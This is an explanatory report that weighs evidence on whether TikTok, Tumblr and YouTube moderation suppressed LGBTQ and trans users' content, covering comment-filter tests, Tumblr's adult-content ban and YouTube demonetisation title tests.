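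TikTok blocked terms including the German for "gay" and "homosexual", as well as "queer" and "LGBTQ". It also blocked "porn" and "sex", which the journalists attributed to the protection of minors, and "Auschwitz" and "National Socialism". DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) reports that TikTok partially blocked "transsexual". Users who posted a blocked comment could still see it and had no sign that nobody else could. This meets even the narrow definition of shadowbanning that Twitter used when it denied the practice.

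A test like this is much stronger evidence of suppression than a fall in views. Suppose one account posts "lovely video" under a clip and then "lovely queer video", and a second account can see only the first comment. The comments differ by one word, and each is either visible or not. None of the innocent causes of a drop in views applies, because a comment can be visible without interesting anybody. When a creator's surgery video gets 900 views instead of 20,000, the subject, footage, day and competition have all changed at once, and the creator cannot repeat the week to see which of them mattered.

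The hashtag tests have the same strength. The main alternative explanation for the comment test's results is spam filtering, since TikTok tries to stop people from posting the same comment repeatedly, and new accounts that comment all day look suspicious. The other 81 terms count against this explanation, because the same journalists tested them with the same kind of accounts and they did not fail as consistently.

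DW quotes TikTok as saying that it filtered potentially harmful comments automatically, that the procedure "was not targeted in this case" and that it was working at full speed on a revision. The journalists had also found that TikTok blocked the name of Peng Shuai, a Chinese tennis player who had accused a senior official of sexual assault. TikTok said this was because "Shuai" contains "hua", an insulting Austrian word for sex workers. If that is true, the filter matched strings of letters regardless of meaning, and would have hidden kind comments about queer people as well as cruel ones.

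The test shows that ordinary words for LGBTQ people were among those TikTok banned in comments. Catharina Felke, one of the reporters, told DW that the ban disproportionately affected LGBTQ terms, but the test does not fully support this, because the proportion depended on which 100 words the journalists chose. The test covered only comments, so it provides no evidence that TikTok recommended fewer videos by LGBTQ creators in Germany.

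TikTok stopped blocking some of the terms after the report. The same newsrooms later tested again, and TAG24's *Is TikTok censoring LGBTQ+ phrases with hidden word filters?* reports that "Auschwitz" and "National Socialism" were no longer blocked but "gay" and "LGBTQ" still were. The newsrooms found at least 20 blocked words, including the names of common drugs. TikTok admitted that it had flagged comments that broke no rule and said it would keep training its systems.

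These results make it look sensible for LGBTQ users to disguise words that might be moderated. Xtra Magazine, a Canadian LGBTQ publication, describes people on TikTok writing "le$bean" for lesbian and "tr@ns" for trans to avoid moderation. These spellings could well get past a crude word list, but neither the comment test nor the hashtag tests measured whether the plain spelling would have reduced a video's audience.

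### What a removal notice leaves open

Trans creators' complaints about removed videos rest on weaker evidence, because outsiders can usually learn only that a video was removed, which rule the notice cited, and whether the video was restored on appeal.

Suppose TikTok deletes Sam's surgery video for nudity and restores it on appeal two days later. The restoration does not show why TikTok deleted the video, or whether it would also have deleted one of a shirtless man who was not trans. If TikTok had refused the appeal, that would not prove the deletion was right, because the second moderator might have made the same mistake as the first.

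A researcher also can't easily settle the matter with a test like the German one, which changes one word in a comment and leaves everything else alone. The equivalent test would require uploading Sam's video again with a different person in it but the same scars, voice and lighting, which nobody can do.

TikTok offers its restoration rate as evidence of accuracy. In a reply to an article about organised mass reporting, it says that it acts on violations, not the number of reports, and that it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025. But that is a share of all removed videos, including those whose creators never appealed, and it includes only the mistakes TikTok recognised, so the true error rate could be much higher. A worldwide figure also can't be used to tell whether TikTok wrongly removes trans creators' videos more often than other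 people's.

### The rules in 2026

TikTok now states in its Community Guidelines that it keeps posts labeled "FYF Ineligible" out of the For You feed and does not guarantee that it will recommend other posts. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the August 2026 wording in its *Tiered Content Moderation Framework*. Creators can appeal this decision, and a post can return to the feed if the appeal succeeds, according to TikTok's 2025 help page *Content violations and bans*.

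The same guidelines contain the exceptions for gender-affirmation surgery and for trans people's bare chests. An earlier update, according to a headline in Tubefilter's *Community Guidelines*, explicitly banned misgendering, deadnaming (calling trans people by a name they have given up) and content promoting conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexuality or gender. Such rules can protect LGBTQ users from abuse, but they also give moderators more chances to make mistakes. Xtra Magazine reports that GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, urged TikTok to enforce its policies with more nuance and warned against over-policing legitimate LGBTQ content.

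All of this wording comes from the public rules and predates the replacement that TikTok announced for 24 September 2026. The Turkish rules and the "Auto R" mark were internal instructions that users learned about only because someone leaked them, so fair public rules are not enough to establish what moderators and software actually do.

TikTok transferred its American operations in January 2026, and Techdirt's *tiktok ban* puts ByteDance's remaining stake at 19.9%. Open Terms Archive, which tracks terms and policies, records that TikTok rewrote its American terms of service, privacy policy and several other texts on 23 January, but does not list the Community Guidelines among them.

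There is no published LGBTQ-specific evidence about the American service since the transfer, whether a leaked rule, an admission or a repeat of the hashtag or comment tests. Researchers have examined claims that it suppressed political videos in 2026, but a finding about politics would not show how it treats LGBTQ creators. Repeating the old tests would take only a few accounts, a list of words and some time.

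## How did Tumblr's adult-content rules affect trans users?

Tumblr, a blogging site launched in 2007, publicly announced its ban on adult content in December 2018, whereas TikTok's harshest rules became public through leaks. The existence of Tumblr's ban is therefore undisputed, but it is less clear how much more it harmed trans users than other people, and how much of the harm came from the rule rather than the software that enforced it. Tumblr has since made several other moderation errors that users connected with the ban, but those errors had different causes.

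### What trans bloggers used Tumblr for

*Tumblr was a trans technology* (Haimson, Dame-Griff and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 20 people who kept transition blogs, recording their gender transitions in words, photographs and video. Ten were trans women, seven trans men and three non-binary. The researchers found them by searching Tumblr for tags about being trans.

The bloggers valued Tumblr largely because the people they knew were not on it. Alexia posted pictures of the makeup she tried on at midnight without worrying that someone would find out. Eva's Tumblr page showed the person she was becoming, while her Facebook page mostly showed how she looked at the time. Tumblr allowed pseudonyms, so people could try out a name and an appearance among strangers doing the same.

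Trans users' photographs also gave other users medical information. Amos, a non-binary person of colour, looked for pictures of how surgical scars fade on skin that wasn't white, found none that helped and began posting. Pictures of chest-surgery scars have to show a bare chest to be useful.

Haimson and colleagues call Tumblr a "trans technology" because people could change there over time, away from their existing friends and family, and because its policies allowed erotic material. The last condition is the most debatable. They use "erotic" broadly, to include surgical photographs that an outsider might mistake for pornography. Someone could agree that trans people need a place for those photographs without agreeing that it must also allow pornography.

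The bloggers had mixed feelings about Tumblr's openness. Many pornographic blogs followed trans users, and Eva said she had to block hundreds of them, along with "chasers", people who fetishise trans people. A ban on pornography could in principle have made the site more comfortable for her.

Tumblr also misclassified trans content before the ban. Some interviewees said it had marked harmless posts as unsuitable for work because they were tagged #ftm ("female to male"). In June 2017 the company apologised because Safe Mode, a new optional filter, was hiding innocent LGBTQ posts. Engadget's *Tumblr apologizes for filtering out LGBTQ+ content* (2017) explains that the filter hid every post from any blog labelled explicit.

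Online services had been treating trans discussion as sexual for decades. Haimson and colleagues recount that, before 1994, America Online barred the words "transvestite" and "transsexual" from public chat room names, and CompuServe put its trans area inside an age-restricted forum on sexuality.

Haimson had already published work from these interviews in 2018, so they are good evidence of what trans bloggers stood to lose from the ban. The interviews do not show how many posts Tumblr later hid.

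### What Tumblr banned, and why

In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr from its app store. According to *Tumblr Repair Work* (Neill Hoch, 2025), Tumblr's automatic filters had failed and an audit had found child pornography on the site. On 3 December Jeff D'Onofrio, Tumblr's chief executive, announced that the site would ban adult content from 17 December.

Many people concluded that Apple had forced the change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks Apple probably played a part but points out that Indonesia had also blocked Tumblr that year over pornography. EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* also points to a new American law, SESTA/FOSTA, that made platforms liable for users' posts connected with prostitution. Tumblr was also losing money, and Haimson and colleagues believe fear of putting off advertisers contributed. Tumblr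 never confirmed any of these explanations.

D'Onofrio asked readers not to confuse the new policy with the existing ban on child abuse images. EFF replied that Tumblr should have hired people to enforce that ban. This is a fair criticism, though banning all pornography saves a site from having to work out which of the people in it are adults. None of the likely motives had anything to do with trans people, so if the ban was biased, it was a case of disparate impact.

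The rule covered photographs, videos and animated images showing human genitals or "female-presenting nipples", and any depiction of a sex act, including in drawings. The phrase about nipples drew a lot of ridicule. It made the rule depend on whether a chest looked female, a test that is hard to apply to many trans and non-binary people.

Tumblr made exceptions for nipples in pictures of breastfeeding, birth and its aftermath, and health-related situations such as mastectomy or gender confirmation surgery. It also allowed written erotica, nudity in art, and nudity connected with politics or news. If Sam, the invented creator with the surgery video, had posted it on Tumblr that December, the rules would have allowed it both because his chest looked male and because he was showing the results of surgery.

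Haimson and colleagues write that the material Tumblr considered pornographic on transition blogs was often related to surgery. The written rule expressly allowed such material, so this is better understood as a complaint about enforcement. Trans users who posted sexual pictures of themselves had a different complaint. They lost something they valued, but Tumblr had not misjudged their posts, because the rule banned such pictures.

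### The filter's mistakes

Tumblr relied on automated tools to find adult content and on people to train and correct them. "We know there will be mistakes," D'Onofrio wrote in the announcement. The Verge's *Tumblr is already flagging innocent posts as porn* (2018) describes users reporting mistakes the same day. The filter flagged images of puppies, raw chicken and fully clothed people. On a blog about design patents run by Sarah Burstein, a law professor, it flagged images of a tyre, a boot scrubber and an inflatable flamingo. Nearly all the flagged images on her blog were black-and-white line drawings.

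Tumblr's filter flagged even the company's own examples of what it still allowed, according to Techdirt's *Filters Suck Out Loud* (2018). An exception for surgery helped trans users little if the software could not recognise the pictures that the exception covered. They could appeal, but people looking for pictures of healed scars could not see a flagged post while it was hidden. Tumblr apologised when the ban took effect, The Week's *Tumblr apologises as 'lazy' porn ban comes into effect* reports.

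EFF lists several LGBTQ posts among those that Tumblr's filter wrongly flagged, including a selfie with the word "lesbian", a video game character on a pride flag and a post about a relative's death from AIDS. Users shared the most ridiculous and upsetting cases under the hashtag #TooSexyforTumblr. These examples prove that the filter hid acceptable LGBTQ posts, but not that it hid them more often than other posts, since it also flagged pictures of puppies.

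There is still good reason to expect that trans users fared worse. Suppose the filter wrongly flagged 10% of acceptable pictures that showed bare skin and 1% of all other acceptable pictures. If half of a transition blogger's acceptable pictures showed skin, the filter would wrongly flag 5.5% of them overall. If only a tenth of a typical user's did, it would wrongly flag 1.9%. The transition blogger's rate would be almost three times as high, even though the filter treated any given kind of picture the same way for everyone.

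Those numbers are invented, and Tumblr has not published the real ones. Tumblr admitted that its 2018 filter made many errors, but nobody outside the company has measured whether they affected trans users more than other users.

The ban could also hurt people whose posts stayed up. A transition blog depends on readers who have been through the same thing, and many users left Tumblr after the ban. Neill Hoch interviewed 11 people who were still active in 2021 and 2022, and most had noticed their feeds moving more slowly than before. However, Haimson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that many trans people still used the site.

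### What New York City got Tumblr to change

New York City's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's anti-discrimination law, began investigating Tumblr in December 2018 after seeing reports that the ban would affect LGBTQ users more than others. Tumblr signed a settlement in January 2022, and Robertson reported the terms the following month in *Tumblr is settling with NYC's human rights agency over alleged porn ban*.

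The commission alleged that the ban had disproportionately affected LGBTQ users. One of its lawyers, Alberto Rodriguez, said that the city's rules do not require proof of intent to discriminate, so the commission could pursue a disparate-impact case. But the commission gave no details of its evidence. It never filed a formal complaint, so no court examined the claim.

Tumblr agreed to do the following:

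- Within 180 days, hire an expert on sexual orientation and gender identity to help train its moderators.
- Hire someone who also understood image classification, to check whether its software was more likely to flag LGBTQ content.
- Re-examine 3,000 old cases in which users had successfully appealed, and look for patterns that might indicate bias.
- Revise its appeals process.

Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, bought Tumblr from Verizon in 2019. Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement* reports that Automattic had already replaced the software that classified adult images, and that human reviewers now made the final decision on appeals.

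The settlement is weak evidence that the allegation was true. Automattic had reasons to settle even if the allegation was false, because it had not designed the ban, wanted to win back LGBTQ users and had far fewer lawyers than the largest platforms. Rodriguez called the change of ownership "a turning point in the investigation". The commission might also have struggled in court, because American judges have given platforms broad freedom to moderate under the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects them from many lawsuits over users' posts.

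The two reviews were the most promising part of the agreement, but neither was well suited to measuring what happened in 2018. Tumblr had already replaced the original classifier, so testing the current one would reveal little about the old one's mistakes. The 3,000 appeals did concern past decisions, and Tumblr had admitted an error in all of them, which avoids the usual argument about whether a post broke the rules.

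Successful appeals alone still cannot show how often the software was wrong about each group. Suppose 900 of the 3,000 successful appeals involved LGBTQ posts. If LGBTQ posts made up 30% of all acceptable posts on Tumblr, the filter was wrong about them as often as about other posts. If they made up 10%, it was wrong about them nearly four times as often. Both comparisons assume that LGBTQ users were as likely as others to appeal.

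The commission alleged a disparity and Tumblr agreed to look for one, but neither review seems to have led to any published figures.

### Contractors who mislabelled trans posts

In 2022 Tumblr relaxed its ban on nudity and introduced "community labels", as The Mary Sue reported. A post could carry a general "mature" label or a more specific one, such as "sexual themes", and users chose in their settings whether to see such posts. A wrong label could therefore hide a post from much of its audience even if Tumblr didn't remove it.

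In 2023, some trans users had their posts wrongly labeled as mature or sexual. The fullest account is a statement that several trans employees published on Tumblr's staff account in early 2024. They said that outside contractors hired to apply the labels had made these mistakes and were responsible for a "larger trend of mislabeling trans-related content". Tumblr discovered the problem largely because users reported it. It then stopped the contractors from applying labels and added more oversight.

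This is the clearest admission in Tumblr's history because the employees said that the errors concerned trans content in particular, whereas in 2018 Tumblr had admitted only that its filter made mistakes. The statement gives no count of the posts and no error rate for other subjects to compare with. It also doesn't explain why the contractors made the errors. They may have disliked trans people, or they may have had poor instructions and assumed that any picture of a changing body was sexual.

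Matt Mullenweg, Automattic's chief executive, had given a different account a few days earlier, quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Tumblr CEO's public 'meltdown' is latest hit to site's reputation* (2024). He said one outside moderator had made transphobic decisions and had also been selling moderation. Automattic had that person fired and later ended its relationship with the moderator's firm. The trans employees said the dismissal concerned an unrelated incident, which Mullenweg had wrongly linked to the mislabelling.

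Preventing a repeat depends on whether one moderator or a whole team was at fault. Firing a bigoted moderator solves the problem if that person caused it, but if a whole team was labelling trans posts as sexual, the fault probably lay in its training or supervision. The employees' account deserves more weight here, since they were publicly correcting their chief executive and had little to gain by making the failure look larger. They also said that LGBTQ staff had wanted to be more open about the mislabelling when Tumblr first announced it, but that leaders had overruled them.

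An argument over a trans woman's suspension prompted both accounts. Mullenweg said Tumblr had banned her for threatening its staff, and quoted a post in which she wished him a cartoonish death involving exploding hammers. The employees replied that the post was not a realistic threat and had not been the deciding factor. Many users suspected Tumblr was also punishing people for posting transition photographs. The employees denied this, saying such photographs were within the rules and had played no part in her suspension.

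One suspension, justified or not, cannot show whether Tumblr treats trans users worse than others. But in their reply, the employees also promised to review which of the tags often used by trans people Tumblr was blocking, and to make those tags available the following week. Users who thought that trans posts had become harder to find therefore had at least one sound reason to think so, apart from the contractors.

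### The false "mature" flags of June 2025

In June 2025 Tumblr users again complained that the site was marking harmless posts as mature. *Tumblr's content-filtering systems have been falsely flagging posts as 'mature'* (Perez, 2025) lists cat animations, fan art and a picture of hands among the flagged posts. The flags reduced the posts' audience because many users had set their accounts to hide mature content.

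This time the cause was an extra layer of moderation for content labels, which Tumblr told Perez it had been testing in its Android app. On its blog, Tumblr acknowledged "incorrect classification issues" and said it would improve the system before extending it to other versions of Tumblr. It was also changing the appeals process to handle more cases.

Users blamed artificial intelligence, but Tumblr would not say what had gone wrong. Perez suggests staff cuts probably contributed. That is possible, but Automattic did not move the support, safety and moderation teams when it shifted most of Tumblr's employees to other work in 2023.

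Perez does not mention trans users, and the examples resemble the pictures of puppies and patents flagged in 2018. Tumblr admitted the errors, but there is no published evidence that they affected trans people more than others, so this episode can't be counted as another case of anti-trans moderation.

### The account bans of March 2026

One Wednesday afternoon in March 2026, an automated system banned a group of Tumblr accounts. *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that numerous users told The Verge the bans seemed to disproportionately affect trans women. Many had received no specific reason. Some received an email saying only that the action followed "an internally-generated report" and that Tumblr might have used automated means to identify the content.

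For someone who has spent years documenting a transition, a ban could take away the only public record of it.

Chenda Ngak, Automattic's head of communications, put the number of affected accounts at "sub-200". She apologized on the company's behalf and said that many of the bans were mistakes, and that the company had restored those users and switched off the system while it worked on improvements. She acknowledged that the wrongly flagged users included trans people, but said there was "no evidence that trans users were disproportionately among" the accounts affected.

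Ngak's statement could mean that Automattic compared the banned accounts with Tumblr's users as a whole and found no difference, or that nobody had made the comparison. Outsiders cannot tell which because the company did not publish a breakdown.

The users' evidence was weak too, because trans women on Tumblr often follow one another and would mostly hear about bans within their own circle. After the 2024 quarrel, they also had reason to distrust Tumblr. Some users also thought Tumblr was punishing people who had protested against a change to reblogging, its system for sharing other people's posts. Ngak denied this as well.

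This dispute would be unusually easy to settle because the number of accounts is so small. Suppose that 5% of active Tumblr users were trans women. In a random group of 200 accounts, one would expect about ten. Twenty or more would turn up by chance less than once in a hundred tries, and 60 would be overwhelming evidence of a disparity. (The real share of trans women on Tumblr is unknown, and the calculation would be less reliable if the system had banned linked accounts together.)

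Some of the 200 may have broken the rules, so a better comparison would use only the accounts that Tumblr restored. Automattic has a list of those accounts. Many users state their gender on their blogs, so a researcher with the owners' permission would need only a few days to compare the restored accounts with a random sample of active ones.

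## Does YouTube restrict or demonetise videos for LGBTQ words?

Many YouTube creators believe that words like "gay" or "trans" can reduce a video's audience or ad income. They had good reason to believe this in the late 2010s. In 2017 YouTube admitted that a filter had wrongly hidden hundreds of thousands of videos with LGBTQ content, and in 2019 three creators showed that changing one word in a title could decide whether a video got ads. There is much less evidence about YouTube today.

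### Restricted Mode

Restricted Mode hides videos on mature subjects from anyone who has it switched on. YouTube introduced it in 2010 for schools and for people who wanted more control over what they saw. In *Restricted Mode*, a March 2017 post, YouTube vice president Wright wrote that the mode accounted for about 1.5% of daily views. Its users are a small part of most creators' audience, but they include pupils whose schools switched it on for them.

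That month, YouTube user Rowan Ellis pointed out in a video that the mode was hiding many videos that mentioned or featured same-sex relationships, according to PR Daily's *YouTube strengthens relationships with LGBTQ and teenage users*. Anyone could check this by turning the filter on and seeing which videos disappeared, so, as with the German test of TikTok comments, nobody had to guess from view counts. The pop duo Tegan and Sara turned it on and reported in a tweet that a number of their music videos had disappeared. The tweet is reproduced in Engadget's *YouTube fixes Restricted Mode issue censoring LGBTQ+ videos* (2017).

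YouTube at first defended Restricted Mode, saying that LGBTQ videos were available in it but "videos that discuss more sensitive issues may not be", according to IBTimes UK's *YouTube responds after 'insidious' Restricted Mode hides LGBTQ+ videos*. Wright then apologised and named four videos that the filter had hidden by mistake. They included Calum McSwiggan's "Coming Out To Grandma" and a comedy sketch about a BBC interview, so the mistakes were not limited to LGBTQ subjects.

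In April, YouTube announced in *An update on Restricted Mode* (2017) that its engineers had fixed a fault in the filter. The fix made 12 million more videos of all types available in Restricted Mode, including "hundreds of thousands featuring LGBTQ+ content".

Hundreds of thousands out of 12 million is about 2% to 8%. If LGBTQ videos made up 1% of the acceptable videos on YouTube, the filter wrongly hid them at a higher rate than other videos, but if they made up 5%, it may not have. YouTube did not publish that share, so its admission proves that the filter wrongly hid LGBTQ videos on a large scale, but not that it hid them at a higher rate.

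The guidelines YouTube published in April still excluded detailed talk about sex, graphic descriptions of violence, and specifics about crimes that ended in death or serious injury. Those rules could have excluded a creator's account of being beaten up for being gay, even if the software worked perfectly. In a later post, *A Message on Pride and LGBTQ Initiatives*, YouTube apologised again and said it had broadened the guidelines to allow non-graphic, personal accounts of difficult events.

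### Testing 15,000 words

Creators had also begun to complain about lost income. MEL Magazine reports that a creator named Somers lost 80% of his normal revenue when YouTube started demonetising his videos in 2017, and that he knew of 40 others with the same problem. Law & Crime reports that a co-host of the gaming channel Geek Remix said putting "lesbian" in a title had led to demonetisation. She contacted YouTube, but the customer service representative did not know why.

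YouTube's upload process let creators investigate demonetisation. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in 2020, a creator could upload a video as unlisted, which kept it from the general public. Within 20 to 60 minutes, the software would decide whether the video was suitable for ads. A yellow dollar icon meant it was not. The creator could then edit the video or its title and try again, or appeal to a human reviewer.

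In the summer of 2019, three people used this process to find out which words led the software to penalise videos. They go by Andrew, who ran the channel YouTube Analyzed, Sealow, who headed a research firm called Ocelot AI, and Een, of the commentary channel Nerd City. According to The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds*, Andrew tested about 15,300 words by hand in June and early July, drawn from Webster's Dictionary, Urban Dictionary and Google search results. Sealow then ran an automated second round of 14,000 words, which ended on 21 July.

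For each word, the testers uploaded a video one or two seconds long with the word as its title and nothing in the picture or sound that could put off an advertiser. They then waited about two hours for the monetisation decision. They told Tubefilter that the channel had no earlier demonetisation that might have affected the software's decisions (*Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency Amid New Study*, 2019).

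About 900 of the words tested, roughly 6%, caused a video to lose its ads. "Gay" did so consistently. Results were mixed for "lesbian", "bisexual" and "queer", but videos with these words usually kept their ads, as did videos with "transgender". Videos with "straight" or "heterosexual" kept their ads. The popular claim that YouTube demonetised videos for LGBTQ words was therefore accurate for "gay" but considerably exaggerated for some of the others.

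Many of the other results make little sense. Tubefilter reports that "abortion" always lost its ads while "abortions" always kept them, and that the software marked "bold" and "Colorado" as unsuitable for advertisers but accepted some crude slurs against gay men. The results may have been so erratic because a blank video with a one-word title gives the software very little to analyse.

Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, sorted some of the demonetised words in the testers' spreadsheet by subject. They counted 51 related to gender, 33 to disability, 17 to sexual orientation and 16 to race. The list also included "audit", "bias" and "evidence". The counts would be more informative alongside the number of words tested in each category. If the testers tried 60 words about gender, 51 demonetisations would be damning, but if they tried 1,000,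 the rate would be slightly below the average for the whole list.

### Changing one word in a title

The testers' better experiment used whole titles. According to Kingsley and colleagues, the testers took 100 titles from the top search results for "gay", "lesbian" and "LGBTQ", and checked that the videos complied with YouTube's policies. They uploaded test videos with the original titles, and 33 of the 100 lost their ads. When they uploaded the videos again with the LGBTQ words replaced by words such as "friend" and "happy", all 33 got their ads back. Tubefilter says the titles were made up, but the published examples look like real ones.

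This is a paired test, which compares the results for two versions of a thing that differ in one respect. Lothian-McLean (2019) reports in *YouTube comes under criticism for 'demonetising queer content'* that one of the 33 titles was "Top 10 Lesbian Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married". Replacing "Lesbian" with "Friend" gives "Top 10 Friend Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married", which is odd English but keeps everything else about the video the same, including the channel, footage and length. No viewers have seen either version, so none of them can have reported it. If only the first version gets a yellow icon, the obvious explanation is the word "lesbian".

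One pair could still be a fluke, because the software sometimes gave different results for the same word, but 33 pairs are much less likely to be. If the LGBTQ words made no difference and the software rejected a third of such titles at random, the chance that all 33 rejected titles would pass on a second upload would be 0.67³³, or about two in a million.

That calculation assumes the software stayed the same throughout. The testers uploaded the originals first and the altered versions afterwards, so an update to YouTube's classifier in between could explain why all 33 passed. They could have ruled this out by uploading the originals again at the end or by mixing the two sets. A badly timed update seems unlikely, though, since "gay" had already failed consistently in the single-word tests.

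The yes-or-no result also doesn't show how much the word mattered. The testers believed that YouTube's software gave each title a score and compared it with a threshold, which Sealow suggested might be 0.35, as an example. Suppose the word "lesbian" adds 0.1 to any title's score. A title that would otherwise score 0.3 rises to 0.4 and loses its ads, while one that would otherwise score 0.1 rises to 0.2 and keeps them. The test detects the word's effect only in the first case. The 67 titles that kept their ads therefore show that an LGBTQ word was not enough by itself to demonetise a video, but the words may still have raised those titles' scores.

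For the same reason, the result does not show that a third of LGBTQ videos lost their ads. The testers chose titles from the top of the search results, and because their clips were blank, the software's score depended mostly on the title. In a ten-minute video, the footage and speech might also raise or lower the score.

"Friend" and "happy" are also unusually inoffensive words, and the software may have demonetised titles for any mention of sexuality. Changing the title to "Top 10 Straight Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married" would have tested this directly. The single-word results suggest that this title would have kept its ads, since "straight" and "heterosexual" did, but a result for one word need not hold for a full title.

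The tests also ended before any human reviewed the videos. A creator could appeal, and YouTube told The Verge that its human reviewers applied its policies on LGBTQ terms properly. If they did, the word would only have delayed monetisation. But Kingsley and colleagues note that most views come in the first day or two after publication, so a creator who won an appeal on the third day might already have lost most of the income. Waiting for the appeal before publishing would avoid that loss but delay the video, and Dunna and colleagues say a review could take anywhere from a few hours to weeks.

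### Was there a list?

YouTube denied keeping a list of LGBTQ words that trigger demonetisation. It said that it used machine learning systems to judge videos against its advertising rules, that these sometimes made mistakes, and that successful appeals helped to correct the systems.

The denial is compatible with the testers' findings, since a classifier trained on past decisions can learn to penalise videos for the word "gay" even if nobody has put it on a list. Sealow thought this had happened, because human reviewers had confirmed the demonetisation of both LGBTQ creators who talked openly about sex and people who attacked such creators. The testers said they did not believe YouTube was purposely homophobic. Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* (2019) quotes their warning against reading their spreadsheet as a list of banned words.

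Google did use word lists elsewhere in its advertising business. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) found that Google blocked searches for some hate terms in the tool advertisers used to find videos to advertise on. That tool is separate from the software that decides whether a creator's video can earn money, so the finding does not contradict YouTube's denial.

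YouTube also said in its defence that it checked every new demonetisation classifier for bias, by comparing sample videos from LGBTQ creators with videos from the whole of YouTube, and that it was applying demonetisation fairly. This is the right kind of comparison, and only YouTube could make it, but the company gave no figures. The check could also miss the effect that the testers found. If 5% of LGBTQ creators' videos had "gay" in the title and a third of those lost their ads because of the word, the creators' overall demonetisation rate would rise by less than two percentage points, which a small sample might not reveal.

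Creators were more concerned with which words to use in their titles than with whether YouTube had a list of penalised words. The Verge describes a YouTuber, Petty Paige, who flashed a yellow dollar sign on screen to direct viewers to a linked document explaining why she was using substitute words.

### What 355,000 videos revealed

Dunna and colleagues tracked 354,884 real videos from July to September 2020, whereas the title tests used artificial ones. They collected channels from YouTube's Trending page and from links posted on political and controversial Reddit forums. They then checked each new video's page at least every two hours for the code that shows ads. At the time, YouTube ran ads only on videos that were earning money for their creators, so if the code disappeared, that indicated demonetisation.

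About 0.5% of the videos lost their ads after publication, and the rate was practically the same (0.512%) for videos with LGBTQ words in their captions. YouTube later restored ads to 30.1% of all the demonetised videos, but to only 21.2% of those with LGBTQ words in their captions. Dunna and colleagues saw no alarming difference in these rates and concluded that YouTube had not disproportionately demonetised LGBTQ videos.

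That conclusion rests on very few cases. They report 740 videos with LGBTQ captions, and 0.512% of 740 is fewer than four. Even if YouTube had demonetised such videos at twice the usual rate, the total would have been only about seven. The printed figures are also slightly inconsistent, since no whole number of videos out of 740 comes to 0.512%, and 21.2% of four videos is less than one. The percentages may come from a larger set of videos than the printed count, but as printed they are weak evidence.

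Dunna and colleagues also could not observe the stage at which the 2019 testers had found the problem. If a creator uploaded a video with "gay" in the title and the software rejected it for ads before publication, they would have recorded a video that never had ads. They excluded 40,851 such videos because they could not tell whether the software or the creator had kept ads off. Their findings therefore do not conflict with the testers', since the software could have rejected titles with "gay" at upload and then treated the videos that got through like any others.

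Dunna and colleagues' results are evidence against YouTube using a crude list of forbidden words. The riskiest word in a title was "spiderman", and only 30.3% of videos with it lost their ads. But very few of the demonetised videos had LGBTQ words in their titles, so the researchers could not draw useful conclusions about those words.

The study could detect a large disparity when a topic had enough videos. YouTube removed ads from 4.23% of videos about Islam, more than eight times the average, and restored them to only 1.9% of those videos. The researchers looked at some of these videos and could not work out why. Small channels also fared worse than large ones on appeal. YouTube restored ads to about 20% of demonetised videos from channels with under 100,000 subscribers and 41% from those with over a million. This gap would hurt an LGBTQ creator with a small audience regardless of how the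 software treated the word "gay".

### What creators said about it

Kingsley and colleagues interviewed 20 YouTube creators in 2021 and read 580 tweets about demonetisation. They wanted to record what creators believed and did not try to repeat the title tests. Most interviewees were straight men, some of whom made videos about LGBTQ or Black subjects, so the interviews are weak evidence of how often LGBTQ creators lost income.

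The most common theory about LGBTQ videos was that the software reacted to keywords and mistook the subject for something sexual. Several LGBTQ interviewees said they had escaped demonetisation because they didn't make videos about being LGBTQ, and some of them avoided the subject so as not to lose money. Their accounts suggest that the subject of a video mattered more than who made it. They also suggest that self-censorship could keep a disparity from showing up in YouTube's own comparison of LGBTQ and other creators, as it can in surveys.

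One interviewee's Pride video kept its ads, but comments containing LGBTQ words went to the spam folder while other comments did not. Another creator planned to consult the testers' spreadsheet before every upload. The spreadsheet's list included "Colorado", so relying on it would have had drawbacks as well as benefits.

### Divino Group v. Google

In August 2019, a few weeks before the testers published their results, eight LGBTQ creators sued YouTube and its owner Google in California. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *LGBT Video-Makers Sue YouTube Claiming Discrimination*, they said YouTube removed advertising from videos with "trigger words" such as "gay" or "lesbian", often labelled LGBTQ videos as sensitive or mature, and kept them out of search results and recommendations. One creator said the fee for a sponsored video had fallen from $8,000 to $800. The creators also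 accused Google of abusing monopoly power, according to gnovis' *Restriction Mode*. YouTube replied that sexual orientation and gender identity played no role in deciding whether a video could earn money or appear in search.

The creators wanted a jury trial but did not get one. In January 2021 a federal magistrate judge dismissed their free-speech claim because the First Amendment restrains the government, and YouTube is a private company. Google also relied on Section 230. The creators amended their complaint, but the case ended in dismissal.

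The dismissal did not settle whether YouTube was biased. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy. The free-speech claim would have failed even if YouTube had demonetised every video with "gay" in the title. The creators would have needed to get past the motion to dismiss to put the classifier's record before a jury. The dismissal is therefore not evidence that YouTube was fair, just as Tumblr's settlement with New York City was not evidence of guilt.

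### The complaint of July 2026

Dan Howell and Phil Lester, a comedy duo and couple who built their careers on YouTube, discussed demonetisation in an interview with The New Zealand Herald. Gay Express' *Youtubers Dan and Phil Say They have Been Demonetised for Saying “Gay”* (2026) quotes Lester as saying "we're getting demonetised a lot". Howell blamed automated systems, which he said treat "gay" as inappropriate and demonetise videos. Lester added that certain keywords could also stop a platform from promoting a video.

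They did not name the platform, though fans assumed they meant YouTube. Gay Express does not report any reply from YouTube to the interview. It gives only the company's existing position that it has no policy of prohibiting or automatically demonetising LGBTQ content.

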